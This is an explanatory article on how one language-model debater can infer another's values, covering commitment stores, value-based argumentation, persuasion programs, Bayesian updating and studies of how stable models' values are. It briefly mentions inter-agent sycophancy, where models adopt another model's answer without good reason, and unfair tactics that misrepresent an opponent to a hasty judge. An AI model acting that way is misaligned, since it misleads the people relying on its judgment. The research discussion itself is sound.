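# Modelling an opponent's values in debates between language models

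## What does it mean to model an opponent's values in a debate?

A large language model is an AI system that produces text. Researchers can have two of them debate by giving each a position and having them take turns writing arguments and replies. Opponent modelling means keeping a running estimate, called the opponent model, of what the other side believes, what it values and what it will probably say next. Values are the priorities by which someone ranks outcomes or reasons, such as liberty over safety, and they stay much the same from one topic to another.

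People model their opponents' values in everyday arguments. In an example from *Strategic Argumentation Dialogues for Persuasion* (Hadoux, Hunter and Polberg, 2021), a doctor who wants a patient to look after their heart may bring up the patient's family. The doctor has guessed what the patient cares about and picked an argument to match.

Suppose two language-model agents debate a proposal to fit every private car with a speed limiter, a device that stops the car from exceeding a set speed. Agent A argues for the proposal and agent B against it, but A does not know why B objects. B may value liberty most and object to any machine that overrules a driver. It may value fairness most and object that poorer drivers would struggle to pay for the device. Or it may have no stake in the matter and oppose limiters only because of its instructions.

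### Three ways of winning

How much A gains by finding out depends on what counts as winning.

In some debates A wins by changing B's mind. Argumentation theorists call this a persuasion dialogue or, in its more orderly form, a critical discussion. In *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, Walton (1993) writes that an arguer in a critical discussion generally builds on premises that the other party already accepts. B is then both A's opponent and the party A is trying to persuade, so a good model of B helps A a great deal. If B is worried about the price of the device, a long argument about the freedom of pedestrians is wasted effort. But in *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue*, Prakken (2006) treats persuasion as a game in which at most one side gives up its point of view and the winner is a side that has kept its own. If B's instructions forbid it ever to change sides, A cannot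 win that game, however well it understands B.

A judged debate works differently, because A wins by convincing a third party, and B doesn't have to change its position. Walton reserves the word "debate" for this case, and he warns that arguments can win over an audience or a referee "without necessarily being very rational". A now needs to model both the judge and B. The judge's values determine which arguments carry weight, while B's values help A predict B's next move and find weaknesses in B's case. If A expects B to talk about cost, for example, it can prepare an answer before B speaks.

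Having a judge also creates an opportunity for unfair tactics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* reports that people are fairly good at spotting bad arguments, yet bad arguments keep working. One proposed explanation is that the arguer aims them at an audience that does not know the details, rather than at the direct victim. A might describe B's worry about cost as indifference to road deaths. B would see the distortion at once, but a judge who had read the transcript quickly might not.

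Language models also argue to reach a joint answer. Several models answer the same question, read each other's reasons and revise, and the group does well if the final answer is good. This partly resembles what Walton calls an inquiry, in which the participants work together to establish a conclusion from premises they know to be true. It also partly resembles deliberation, which in Prakken's account aims at a decision on a course of action, but none of the standard dialogue types fits exactly. Here an opponent model helps A and B locate their disagreement. If both accept that limiters save lives and B objects only to the price, they can recommend limiters with a public subsidy, but a subsidy will not help if B objects to the loss of control. A can also use the opponent model to judge how much weight to give B's agreement, since language models sometimes adopt another model's answer without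 a good reason, a tendency called inter-agent sycophancy.

Negotiation resembles all of these but has a different object, and "concession" means something different in it. A debater concedes by granting an opponent's point, in whole or under a stated condition. Walton describes a concession in negotiation as a sacrifice of goods or services, made in the hope of getting something comparable back. B could drop its opposition to limiters in exchange for a subsidy and still think that A was wrong on every point.

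### What a debater is committed to

An opponent model has to start from what the opponent has said. The usual way to keep track of this goes back to the logician Charles Hamblin, whose book *Fallacies* (1970) proposed that logicians study arguments as moves in a dialogue with rules. Course notes on the book from McMaster University describe one of his devices, the commitment store, which is a running record of the commitments each speaker has made. A commitment is a proposition that a debater has to defend, or at least stop denying, because of what it has said.

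Mackenzie (2011), a former member of Hamblin's seminar, writes in *What Hamblin's Book Fallacies Was About* that Hamblin preferred the word "accepted" to "believed", and that beliefs and other inner states had no part in his theory of formal dialogue. Walton and Johnson contrast his approach with the dominant belief-desire-intention model, in which a rational agent updates its beliefs and uses them to justify its claims. Hamblin's choice is convenient for language models because anyone can log what a model has said without first settling whether it believes anything.

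The rules for updating a store are simple, and Prakken lists the ones that recur across the literature. Write C for the store of the speaker s, d for the dialogue so far and m for the new move. If the speaker claims a proposition φ, then

C_s(d, m) = C_s(d) ∪ {φ}

which means that the new store is the old store with φ added. Conceding φ has the same effect. Retracting φ takes it out again, asking "why φ?" changes nothing, and giving reasons for φ adds the reasons. The opening of the speed-limiter debate would run like this:

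| Turn | Move | A's store afterwards | B's store afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A claims that all private cars should have limiters | limiters for all | empty |
| 2 | B asks why | limiters for all | empty |
| 3 | A answers that limiters would cut road deaths | limiters for all; fewer deaths | empty |
| 4 | B concedes that they would, but claims that limiters should not be compulsory | limiters for all; fewer deaths | fewer deaths; no compulsory limiters |
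| 5 | A asks why not | limiters for all; fewer deaths | fewer deaths; no compulsory limiters |
| 6 | B answers that the burden would fall on ordinary drivers who have done nothing wrong | limiters for all; fewer deaths | fewer deaths; no compulsory limiters; burden on blameless drivers |

After turn 4 B's store holds two propositions that look alike but carry different duties. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, separates assertions from mere concessions. B asserted that limiters should not be compulsory, so A may ask B to defend that. B only conceded that limiters would cut deaths. A may use the point as a premise against B, but it would be out of order for A to demand that B prove it. (Whether B may later take the concession back, and at what price, depends on further rules.)

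The table also omits each debater's hidden commitment, a premise or value that the debater relies on but has not stated. At turn 6, B moves from "this burdens blameless drivers" to "this should not be compulsory", which follows only if burdens of that kind are wrong, and B has not said that they are. Similarly, at turn 3 A moves from fewer deaths to compulsion without saying that the lives saved outweigh any drawbacks of compulsion.

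In dialogue theory, Walton and Krabbe's *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995) combined Hamblin's permissive style of dialogue with a more rigorous school of formal logic, and gave each speaker two kinds of commitment. According to Krabbe, a speaker takes on light-side commitments openly, through what it says in the dialogue. Others can only surmise its dark-side commitments from its background or behaviour, including things it has said elsewhere, and sometimes the speaker is unaware of them too.

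In Walton's example from American politics, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had backed a large expansion of national health care. Its critics replied that real conservatives ought to oppose government bureaucracy wherever the private sector can provide the service. They inferred this commitment from what conservatives generally believe, without needing a statement from the Foundation. Walton thought the inference was enough to put the burden of proof on the Foundation but did not settle the matter. Defenders of the plan answered that there was such a thing as "progressive conservatism". It can therefore be reasonable to infer an opponent's hidden commitments from the kind of speaker they seem to be, even if the inference turns out to be wrong.

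A debater who has made such a guess can test it by asking. In formal games that Walton built in the 1980s, if a player denies a commitment that really is on its dark side, the rules move that commitment to the light side, where the opponent can use it as a premise. But this works only if the dark side is a definite list that can be checked during the game. In a debate between language models, nobody has that list. A has only B's words and perhaps a record of what B has said in other debates.

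A commitment store is public, so both sides can check it, whereas an opponent model is A's private estimate and can be wrong without anyone noticing. Prakken makes a similar distinction between a dialogue system, which fixes which moves are allowed, and the strategies for playing well, which belong to the individual players. Hadoux and colleagues worked on such strategies. They built an automated persuader that uses a model of its listener to choose its arguments, and in their study with human participants it did better than a baseline system with no such model. However, the listeners were people, and the program's goal was to persuade them rather than to beat them in front of a judge.

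### Beliefs, values, sides and goals

To build an opponent model, A has to work out why B made the statements in its commitment store. This takes theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and desires to others and reason from them. Psychologists often test it in children with a story in which somebody moves an object while its owner is out of the room. The child has to predict that the owner will look in the old place, which requires keeping the owner's belief separate from the facts. A debater needs the same skill and sometimes has to apply it twice, as when A considers what B thinks A is about to say.

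Several things could explain B's words. B may believe that limiters are expensive, which is a view about the facts. It may value liberty above safety, which is a ranking of values. Its instructions also assign it a side to defend. And it may have the goal of winning, which it would pursue just as hard if it were assigned the other side.

The side a person argues can differ from what they believe, most plainly in court. Prakken points out that an accused person may publicly defend his innocence while knowing that he is guilty. The prosecutor can hold him to his commitments, but they are a poor guide to his beliefs. Most language-model debaters are in a similar position by design, since someone else has chosen their side.

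Beliefs and values are easier to confuse, and Hadoux and colleagues give two examples that show the difference. In the first, a student is reluctant to join a programme for giving up smoking. She may believe that without cigarettes she will grow anxious about her studies, eat less and lose too much weight, or she may believe that she will eat more and gain too much. Her concerns are the same either way, but offering her free yoga classes to relieve stress addresses only the first belief, so the adviser has to know which one she holds. In the second, a hospital fundraiser stops a passer-by who is probably a professor. The passer-by would find it equally believable that a donation pays for cancer research or for hearing equipment, but is likely to care more about the research, so the fundraiser has to judge the passer-by's concerns correctly.

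A concern in this sense can be as local as wanting to stay healthy during the exams, but values apply more broadly. *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values* (Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) describes values as relatively stable principles that people carry from one situation to another, whereas attitudes and norms tend to belong to a particular context. The study uses a scheme by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who distinguishes 19 basic values and arranges them in a circle. Values close together on the circle tend to serve compatible aims, while those on opposite sides tend to compete. The 19 include freedom to choose one's own actions, concern for the equal treatment of all people, and the security of society. Security is roughly opposite freedom of action, which matches the conflict between A and a B that puts liberty first. Freedom and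 equal treatment are much closer together, so a B that defends one may well care about the other too.

A person's ranking of values often shows only when two of them conflict. Walton imagines a man called Smith who has told his wife many times that family comes before work. During an important business negotiation, Smith hears that his daughter is ill at day care, and he wants to stay in the meeting. Commitment to a job and commitment to a family do not conflict in themselves, but Smith cannot honour both that afternoon. His wife may fairly conclude that the job comes first with him, because a choice that meant giving something up is stronger evidence than what he had said over the years.

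B's assigned side is also distinct from the goal of winning. If B's only goal is to give its side a fair hearing, it will concede A's good points, whereas if its goal is to win, it will concede them only when doing so helps it win.

### One sentence, three opponents

B's full answer at turn 6 might be "A compulsory limiter puts the burden on ordinary drivers who have done nothing wrong."

If B puts liberty first, the burden is the restriction itself. The limiter takes control away from careful drivers who have done nothing to deserve it. A could answer this objection by proposing a limiter that drivers can override, or by arguing that speeding drivers already limit the freedom of everyone who has to cross the road.

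If B puts fairness first, the "burden" is the cost of fitting the device, and "ordinary drivers" are the people for whom that cost is high. An override switch wouldn't help them. A would do better to propose that the state pay for fitting the device to older cars.

If B has no stake beyond arguing its side, the sentence is just an objection that any competent debater would make to a new rule, and neither reply will change B's mind. In a judged debate, A should then choose its answer with the judge in mind and use its model of B only to predict which stock objection will come next.

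The wording doesn't favour any one reading, and the readings can overlap, since a debater with an assigned side may also have values of its own. A could ask whether B would still object if the state paid. If B cares about poorer drivers, it has a reason to soften, but if it cares about liberty or is merely following instructions, it will keep objecting. B's answer can therefore help A identify a concern for fairness, though only as probabilistic evidence. To distinguish a commitment to liberty from an instruction to object, A would need to see what B says about other topics, such as compulsory cycle helmets, preferably when B has no side to defend. That comparison helps only if B's priorities stay the same across topics.

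## Does a language-model debater have stable values to find?

Agent A can model agent B's values only if B has some. If B keeps returning to drivers' freedom in the speed-limiter debate, at least three explanations are possible.

Training may have given B a tendency to rank liberty highly. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then adjust it towards answers that people or other models rate well, and either stage could instil priorities. B's prompt, the text it receives before it answers, may also include an instruction to put liberty first. Or B may have no such priority, and liberty may be the obvious argument for its assigned side.

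A researcher could separate these explanations by running the debate again with one thing changed:

| Change | If liberty comes from training | If it comes from the prompt | If it comes from the assigned side |
|---|---|---|---|
| B argues for limiters instead | B still gives liberty weight, perhaps by proposing an override switch | B still gives liberty weight | B stops raising liberty |
| The researcher deletes any instruction about values | No change | The concern fades | No change |
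| B discusses cycle helmets with no side to defend | The concern returns | It returns if the instruction is still there | It has no reason to return |
| Another model takes B's place | The concern may disappear | It stays | It stays |

These predictions are for pure cases, and a real debater could be a mixture of all three. A can do little more than change the topic during a live debate, so the evidence has to come from experiments.

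### What models choose outside debates

The simplest way for A to learn B's values would be to ask B. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) uses a distinction from economics to explain why this might fail. What people say they prefer (their stated preferences) often differs from what their choices show they prefer (their revealed preferences).

Language models' stated values also differ from the values they act on. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, took 3,000 requests for advice from Reddit and wrote possible responses to each, each expressing one of ten values from an earlier version of Schwartz's scheme. Ten models chose among the responses and also filled in a standard values questionnaire. The correlation between their choices and their questionnaire answers was only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. For the 47 people in the study it was 0.41, so people's accounts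 of themselves matched their choices only slightly better.

However, every pair of models correlated at 0.99 or above in how often they picked each value, and rewording the prompt made little difference. This suggests that A, also a language model, could estimate B's default priorities from its own choices. But the average of the human participants' choices also correlated with the models' at 0.99, even though individual people differed widely. The models may therefore have agreed partly just because certain responses were better advice.

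How well stated values predict choices also depends on how researchers ask. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values in the abstract and then choose between actions in dilemmas. When the models had to pick one value in every abstract comparison, the resulting ranking often predicted their choices poorly. When they could also answer "Depends" or "Equal Preference", the correlation between ranking and choices rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B. But when the models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, many did so most of the time, and the correlation fell to around zero or below. One plausible interpretation is that a model has a few firm priorities and many weak ones, and that forced choices make them all look firm.

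Some evidence suggests that models' priorities become more stable as the models develop. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared models' decisions in everyday dilemmas before and after the prompt named the values at stake. Larger models and those with more training to behave as their developers intended changed their decisions less often, with some exceptions.

The strongest case for stable values comes from Mazeika and colleagues, who in 2025 asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes. They concluded that coherent value systems emerge as models grow, and that rephrasing or translating the questions does not change them. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues tested whether these findings hold while a model is doing a task. They had five models choose between outcomes from a reduced set of 50, either with no task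 or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script.

The broad order of outcomes stayed similar across tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. Models still ranked saving lives above receiving money, for example. But about 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and the rate at which a model would trade one outcome for another typically varied by a factor of about 2.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context. When writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other settings.

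Chance accounts for little of this variation. In a related test of how models rank countries, Trhlik and colleagues found that changing the writing task given to one Llama model produced significant differences in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for paraphrasing and 5% for changing how randomly the model chose its words. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that two models gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions when asked five times to predict the emoji in a tweet, but that task, though subjective, has little to do with values.

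The tasks did not include debate. If these results carry over to it, A could rely on a record of B's behaviour elsewhere for large differences in priority. The record would be less reliable for close calls, which are what people usually debate.

### When debaters choose their own positions

A model's own priorities are most likely to show in a debate where nobody assigns the sides. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, ran thousands of these debates with GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The debates were about 1,000 posts from a Reddit community where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked the posts that had divided commenters most. The models had up to four rounds to agree on who was to blame. The researchers told them to look for the correct verdict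 and not to change their minds merely to reach consensus.

Another model then labelled each explanation with values from a list of 48. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more to empathy and constructive dialogue. An opponent could use this to predict what GPT-4.1 will say, but the labels may not show what drives its verdicts. This is because GPT-4.1 cleared the post's author in about 80% of its opening verdicts, compared with just over half for the other two, and autonomy is a natural reason for clearing someone. The labelling was also approximate, since a human judge and the labelling model often picked different values for the same explanation.

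The values that models invoked also changed during the debate. The overlap between two models' values grew by 30–60% when they began in disagreement and ended in agreement, but by only 6–17% when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's language of personal liberty after changing their verdicts. If B starts invoking liberty halfway through a debate, it may have picked up the theme from A.

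The format had an even larger effect. In the simultaneous version, each model gave a verdict before seeing the other's. GPT-4.1 then rarely revised its opening verdict, doing so in 3.1% of dilemmas against Claude and 0.6% against Gemini. Claude revised 28% of its verdicts against GPT-4.1 and 34% against Gemini, while Gemini revised 33% against Claude and 41% against GPT-4.1.

When the models took turns instead, GPT-4.1 stopped looking stubborn. If Claude spoke first, the pair agreed in the opening round nearly 90% of the time. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, they did so only about 40% of the time. Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to separate two tendencies:

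| Model | Increase in the odds of repeating its own last verdict | Increase in the odds of a verdict for each model that has just given it in the same round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8.3 times | 9.2 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.4 times | 1.0 times (no effect) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 2.8 times | 5.2 times |

GPT-4.1 was the least likely to change a verdict it had already given, but also the most likely to follow an earlier speaker when it had not yet given one. Someone who saw only the simultaneous debates would have concluded that its views were stable and predicted its behaviour in turn-by-turn debates poorly.

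Prompts shifted some of this behaviour. Telling the models to emphasise empathy increased their use of that value by 20–40%, and telling them to focus on convincing the opponent made them revise less. But GPT-4.1 remained less flexible than the others in simultaneous debate even when the prompt put more weight on consensus, which suggests that training had left a lasting difference between the models. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

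### Giving a debater its values

If training leaves a model with only loose priorities, a developer might try to supply firmer ones in the prompt. This works fairly well for a single value. When Huang and colleagues named a value and asked four models to pick the response that expressed it, the models were right 88.7% of the time on average. Accuracy fell when the models had to answer as a person who held the value, but by no more than 6.6% for any model and value.

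A whole ranking is harder to impose. Mahajan and colleagues put each model's own stated ranking of the 16 values into its prompt, and many models' choices then matched the ranking less well than before. Prompted values can also fade. *VALUEFLOW* (2026) tested two models that were told to be either strongly benevolent or strongly the opposite, and then answered 100 questions in one conversation. Both effects weakened towards neutral as the conversation went on. Most debates are much shorter, but in a long one A would do well to give more weight to B's recent statements.

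Giovannelli and Kent (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, present a debate system that turns values into numerical settings. Each debater receives a general outlook on knowledge, such as that of an empiricist, who trusts observation. The value weights belong to a separate agent, the adjudicator, which gives every challenge and every reply one score for logic and another for ethics. The total for each is

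σ = w_L σ_L + w_E σ_E

where σ_L and σ_E are the two scores and the weights w_L and w_E add up to 1. A challenge succeeds if its total beats the reply's by a set margin. Suppose a challenge scores 0.8 for logic and 0.3 for ethics, and the reply scores 0.4 and 0.7. With all the weight on logic the challenge wins by 0.4, and with all the weight on ethics the reply wins by the same amount.

Giovannelli and Kent found a reversal of this kind in debates about free will between an empiricist and a believer in the supernatural, with OpenAI's o4-mini playing every part. The empiricist did better when the judge used logic alone or combined it with duty-based ethics, but the believer did better with similar arguments when the judge used ethics alone. Which arguments succeed in a judged debate may therefore be better evidence of the judge's values than of either debater's.

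Setting w_E to zero removes the ethics score from the sum, but the values of the language model acting as adjudicator can still affect the logic score by influencing which arguments it finds sound. Giovannelli and Kent point out that the model has absorbed values from its training text and from human feedback. They therefore claim only that the explicit values can be seen and adjusted, not that the reasoning is neutral. Likewise, A should not conclude that B has no values because B's prompt mentions none.

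### What an assigned side reveals

An assigned side can hide a model's own leanings. In *Bias in the Mirror*, Rennard, Xypolopoulos and Vazirgiannis (2025) had two copies of a model argue for and against statements on political and moral questions in front of a third copy. The debaters had the same training, so their cases differed because of their instructions. Only the third copy, which had no side, could reveal any leaning of the model's own. It rated its agreement with each statement from −10 to 10 before and after the debate.

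How far the third copy moved depended heavily on the model. The smallest Llama model shifted by 8.8 points on average, almost half of the scale. GPT-4 shifted by 2.5 points, compared with a spread of about 1.4 when the researchers just repeated the question. Qwen2 72B shifted by 0.3, less than its ordinary variation. Rennard and colleagues treat such resistance as a sign of an entrenched view. They also ran debates in which the copy defending the model's original opinion was told to argue badly. Qwen2 72B barely moved there either, whereas Mistral Large shifted by 4.8 points, compared with 1.9 after a fair debate. Some of these models, all of which are now old, thus seem to have opinions that survive argument, at least on these questions, while others give up theirs easily.

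A model's answer can also depend on whether its role involves picking a winner. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) tested five models on questions that divide people, such as whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The models were often neutral when asked directly and given a neutral option. Neutral outcomes were much rarer when two copies of a model debated the question and a third judged the result. On controversial public questions, the share of neutral outcomes fell by 35 to 75 percentage points, depending on the model.

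The debaters argued assigned sides and only the judge took a stance, so the debates do not reveal the debaters' hidden opinions. Replacing the debaters with other models barely changed how often the judge declared a tie. Claude 3.5 Haiku did so in 8–11% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 62–65%. Radharapu and colleagues infer that the judge's stance is probably inherent. However, a steady tie rate only shows how willing a judge is to name a winner, and the judge could still name different winners each time. The neutrality of the direct answers was also partly due to the prompt, because GPT-4o often picked a side when the researchers did not offer a neutral option.

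### Stable dispositions or products of the setting?

One interpretation is that these models have real dispositions that current methods measure imprecisely. Their broad priorities stay the same when the task changes, and some differences between models remain when the instructions change. On this view, the models' stated values are only weakly related to their choices because the questions are poor, and better questions would reveal a more stable ranking of values.

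On the other reading, the setting produces much of what looks like a value. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work in which the apparent coherence of a model's values depended strongly on how researchers elicited them. Trhlik and colleagues similarly describe measured preferences as belonging to a context rather than to the model as a whole.

The second reading fits the close calls better, and those matter most in a debate. An opponent model can still be useful under that reading, because the shifts Trhlik and colleagues found were systematic. If B reliably puts liberty first when it debates and safety first when it writes essays, A can predict B's next argument, provided A's evidence comes from debates in a similar format. Persuading B is harder. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether a new context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what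 the user wants to hear. If only the guess changes, an appeal to liberty might win B's agreement without changing any preference that B would act on elsewhere.

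## How can values be inferred from what an opponent says?

Suppose agent B ranks its values in a fairly steady order when it debates. Agent A can observe only which arguments B puts forward, accepts or rejects, so it has to infer a ranking that would explain those choices.

### How a ranking decides which objections succeed

*Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (Bench-Capon, 2003) gives a standard formal account of this link. It deals with disputes in which nobody has made a mistake. For example, some people want to raise taxes to promote equality, and others want to cut them to promote enterprise. Both groups may accept that the policies would have these effects and that equality and enterprise are both good, but still disagree because they rank the two differently.

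In his framework, a debate consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. Each argument promotes one value. An audience, which can be a single person, is defined by how it ranks the values. If argument x attacks argument y, the attack succeeds for audience a unless

val(y) >_a val(x)

where val(y) is the value that y promotes and >_a means "ranks higher, for a". In other words, an attack fails if the audience cares more about the value behind the attacked argument. The audience can accept y if, for every successful attack on y, it also accepts an argument that successfully attacks the attacker.

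Here are three arguments about speed limiters, arranged in the same pattern as one of Bench-Capon's examples:

| Name | Argument | Value | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | Exempting older cars would cost lives | Safety | Exemption |
| Exemption | Owners of older cars should be exempt, because many could not afford a limiter | Fairness | Equal rule |
| Equal rule | Every driver should have to fit a limiter, because the law should treat all drivers alike | Fairness | Nothing |

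Nothing attacks Deaths, so B accepts it however B ranks the values. If B ranks safety above fairness, Deaths defeats Exemption, so B accepts Equal rule. If B ranks fairness above safety, the attack on Exemption fails. Exemption then defeats Equal rule, since both promote fairness and so neither ranks higher.

| B's ranking | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Safety above fairness | Deaths, Equal rule | Exemption |
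| Fairness above safety | Deaths, Exemption | Equal rule |

If B accepts that exempting older cars would cause deaths, A learns nothing about how B ranks fairness and safety. But if B still wants the exemption, B must rank fairness above safety. Rejecting the exemption is weaker evidence, because in Bench-Capon's framework an attack also succeeds when the audience has no preference between the two values. B may rank safety first or may have no preference.

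Another of his examples, taken from legal theory, shows that an obvious question may not reveal how someone ranks values. Hal, a diabetic, loses his insulin through no fault of his own. He enters the house of Carla, another diabetic, while she is out and uses some of hers. In one version of the arguments, people who put life above property and people who put property above life agree that Hal was justified. They disagree only about whether he has to compensate Carla, so someone who wants to know their ranking should ask about compensation.

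*Audiences in argumentation frameworks* (Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne, 2007) turns this kind of reasoning into a procedure that starts with the complete set of arguments a speaker accepts. Whenever the speaker accepts two arguments and one attacks the other, the procedure records that the speaker ranks the attacked argument's value higher. It then adds any rankings that follow from these. For example, if B ranks liberty above fairness and fairness above safety, it must rank liberty above safety. Next, the procedure checks that the ranking is not circular and that, for every rejected argument, the speaker accepts another that defeats it. If either check fails, no ranking of values can explain the speaker's position.

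### Why different rankings can produce the same speech

Even when the procedure succeeds, the ranking it returns may be incomplete. Suppose B has shown that it ranks both liberty and fairness above safety. B could still rank either liberty or fairness first, and the two rankings call for different replies.

The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of values. Three values can be ranked in six ways, but the 19 in Schwartz's scheme can be ranked in about 120 quadrillion. Bench-Capon expects most disputes to involve only a few values, often two, which keeps the calculation manageable, though A still has to guess which few matter to B.

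The procedure also requires B's position on every argument. In a real debate B will leave some of A's points unanswered, and A can't tell whether B accepted them, rejected them or ran out of room.

Disagreements about facts complicate the inference further. Bench-Capon treats fact as a value that every reasonable audience ranks first, so nobody can reject a known fact because they care more about something else. But some facts are uncertain. In a longer version of the insulin case, a person who puts life first will excuse Hal if they think Carla had plenty of insulin, but not if they think he endangered her. Similarly, B might support an exemption for older cars because it puts fairness first, or because it doubts that the exemption would cause deaths. To tell which, A has to find out whether B accepts that the exemption would cause deaths.

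A single argument can also appeal to more than one value. Bench-Capon's theory gave each argument only one value, and *Preference-based Argumentation: Arguments Supporting Multiple Values* later generalised it to allow several. If B says that drivers should not have to pay for a machine that overrules them, it could be defending fairness, liberty or both.

A more basic difficulty is that B may not have a ranking of values until the debate requires one. Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne quote the philosopher John Searle, who thought that people usually form ordered preferences by reasoning about what to do, rather than starting with them. In their model, a person begins with some arguments they want to keep and others they want to exclude. A politician, for instance, may decide before writing a manifesto that it cannot call for higher taxes. The person then looks for a ranking of values that makes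 the whole position defensible.

Much like the politician, a debater with an assigned side has to keep its conclusion and can adopt any ranking of values that supports it. Even if A reconstructs B's ranking perfectly, A learns only how B built this case, not which values B would put first on another topic.

### How persuasion programs model a listener

The procedure above either finds a ranking that fits or reports that there is none, but it gives A no measure of confidence when several rankings fit. Researchers in computational persuasion, who build programs that choose arguments to change someone's mind, use probabilities to deal with this. Tanja Daub, in a thesis abstract in Gaggl and Thimm's *The Second Summer School on Argumentation* (2016), describes opponent models as sets of beliefs that the opponent might hold, each with a probability. She intended to find the sequence of arguments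 most likely to succeed overall, then plan again for the opponents on whom it would fail.

Hadoux and colleagues tested a more detailed model on people. Their program argued against each participant's opinion on the £9,000 annual tuition fee at UK universities. It chose from 146 arguments that the researchers had written using newspaper articles and online forums, and the participant replied by picking counterarguments from a menu.

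To estimate what a participant would believe, the researchers first asked 80 other people how far they agreed with each argument. They described the answers with beta distributions, which are probability distributions over numbers between 0 and 1. The density at a degree of belief x is proportional to

x^(α−1) × (1−x)^(β−1)

and the average belief is α/(α+β). Because people often fell into distinct groups, the researchers combined several of these distributions. One argument held that everyone should contribute to university education because it is an investment in the economy. For this argument, a distribution with α = 3.41 and β = 3.38 had 85% of the weight and described people with middling views. The other 15% went to a distribution with α = 0.12 and β = 0.45, which described people with extreme views, most of them opposed.

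The program lowered its estimate of how strongly a participant believed a claim when the participant encountered a counterargument. For example, if a participant believed a claim to degree 0.8 and then encountered a counterargument they believed to degree 0.6, the program lowered its estimate for the claim to 0.8 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.32. If the program then answered the counterargument convincingly, the estimate partly recovered.

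The model represented a participant's concerns as a ranking. Annotators labelled the arguments with the concerns they touched on, such as fairness, student finances or the economy, and 110 people ranked these concerns. Decision trees trained on these rankings predicted which of two concerns a new participant would put higher, based on a ten-item personality test and facts such as the person's age and whether they had children. The predicted ranking stayed fixed during the conversation, so the program did not use what participants said to infer their concerns. The equivalent for A would be to predict B's values from which language model B is.

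The program chose its next argument using Monte Carlo tree search. It tried out a possible argument, simulated the rest of the conversation, scored the result, and used the score to decide which possibilities to explore further. After 1,000 simulations, it made the argument with the best results. The simulated participant raised only counterarguments it believed, favoured those that matched its concerns, and sometimes withheld a few.

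The score for each simulated conversation was

reward = concern score × final belief in the program's claim

The concern score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the program passes over arguments about concerns that similar people rank higher. The program multiplies this score by the final belief to get the reward, so a conversation that does badly on either one gets a low reward. For example, a concern score of 0.75 and a final belief of 0.8 give a reward of 0.6.

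Hadoux and colleagues compared this program with one that picked at random from the available counterarguments. Participants rated their opinion from −3 to 3 before and after the dialogue.

| Result | With a model of the participant | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 126 | 119 |
| Average change in opinion | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| Moved towards the program's side | 51.6% | 48.7% |
| Did not move | 7.1% | 14.3% |
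| Moved away from it | 41.3% | 37.0% |

The change in opinion was statistically significant only for the program with a model, but this does not show that the difference between the two programs was significant. Hadoux and colleagues call the results modest. Some of the advantage may also have come from answering more objections. The random program left at least one objection unanswered in 19% of conversations, compared with 2% for the program with a model. In conversations where the program answered every objection, the random one produced the larger average change, 0.203 against 0.165.

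### Updating an estimate during the debate

Unlike that program, A could revise its estimate of B's values after each remark. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, gives the arithmetic. For a hypothesis h about B's values and a remark r,

P(h | r) = P(h) × P(r | h) / Σ P(h′) × P(r | h′)

Here P(h) is A's confidence in the hypothesis before the remark, and P(r | h) is how likely B would be to make the remark if the hypothesis were true. The sum covers all the hypotheses and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

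Suppose A considers three hypotheses, which it treats as equally likely at first: B puts liberty first, B puts fairness first, or B is only arguing its assigned side. B then says that limiters would be acceptable if the state paid for them. A debater worried about poorer drivers would say this, so A gives the statement a probability of 0.6 under the fairness hypothesis. A gives it 0.1 under the liberty hypothesis, because a debater who objects to losing control of the car would rarely say it. Under the third hypothesis A gives it 0.3, because a debater only arguing its assigned side might say it to seem reasonable.

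Later, B objects that limiters would record where people drive. A assigns this objection a probability of 0.7 if B puts liberty first, 0.4 if B is looking for any objection, and 0.2 if B focuses on fairness. These numbers are illustrative.

| | Liberty first | Fairness first | Side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's starting estimate | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability of accepting limiters if the state paid | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
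| Estimate after that remark | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Probability of objecting to data recording | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Estimate after both remarks | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

A single remark can be strongly misleading. After the first remark, A might have built its whole case around a subsidy, but after the second, it should consider B just as likely to have no stake. If B had made the remarks in the opposite order, A would first have put liberty at 0.54 and then reached the same final estimates.

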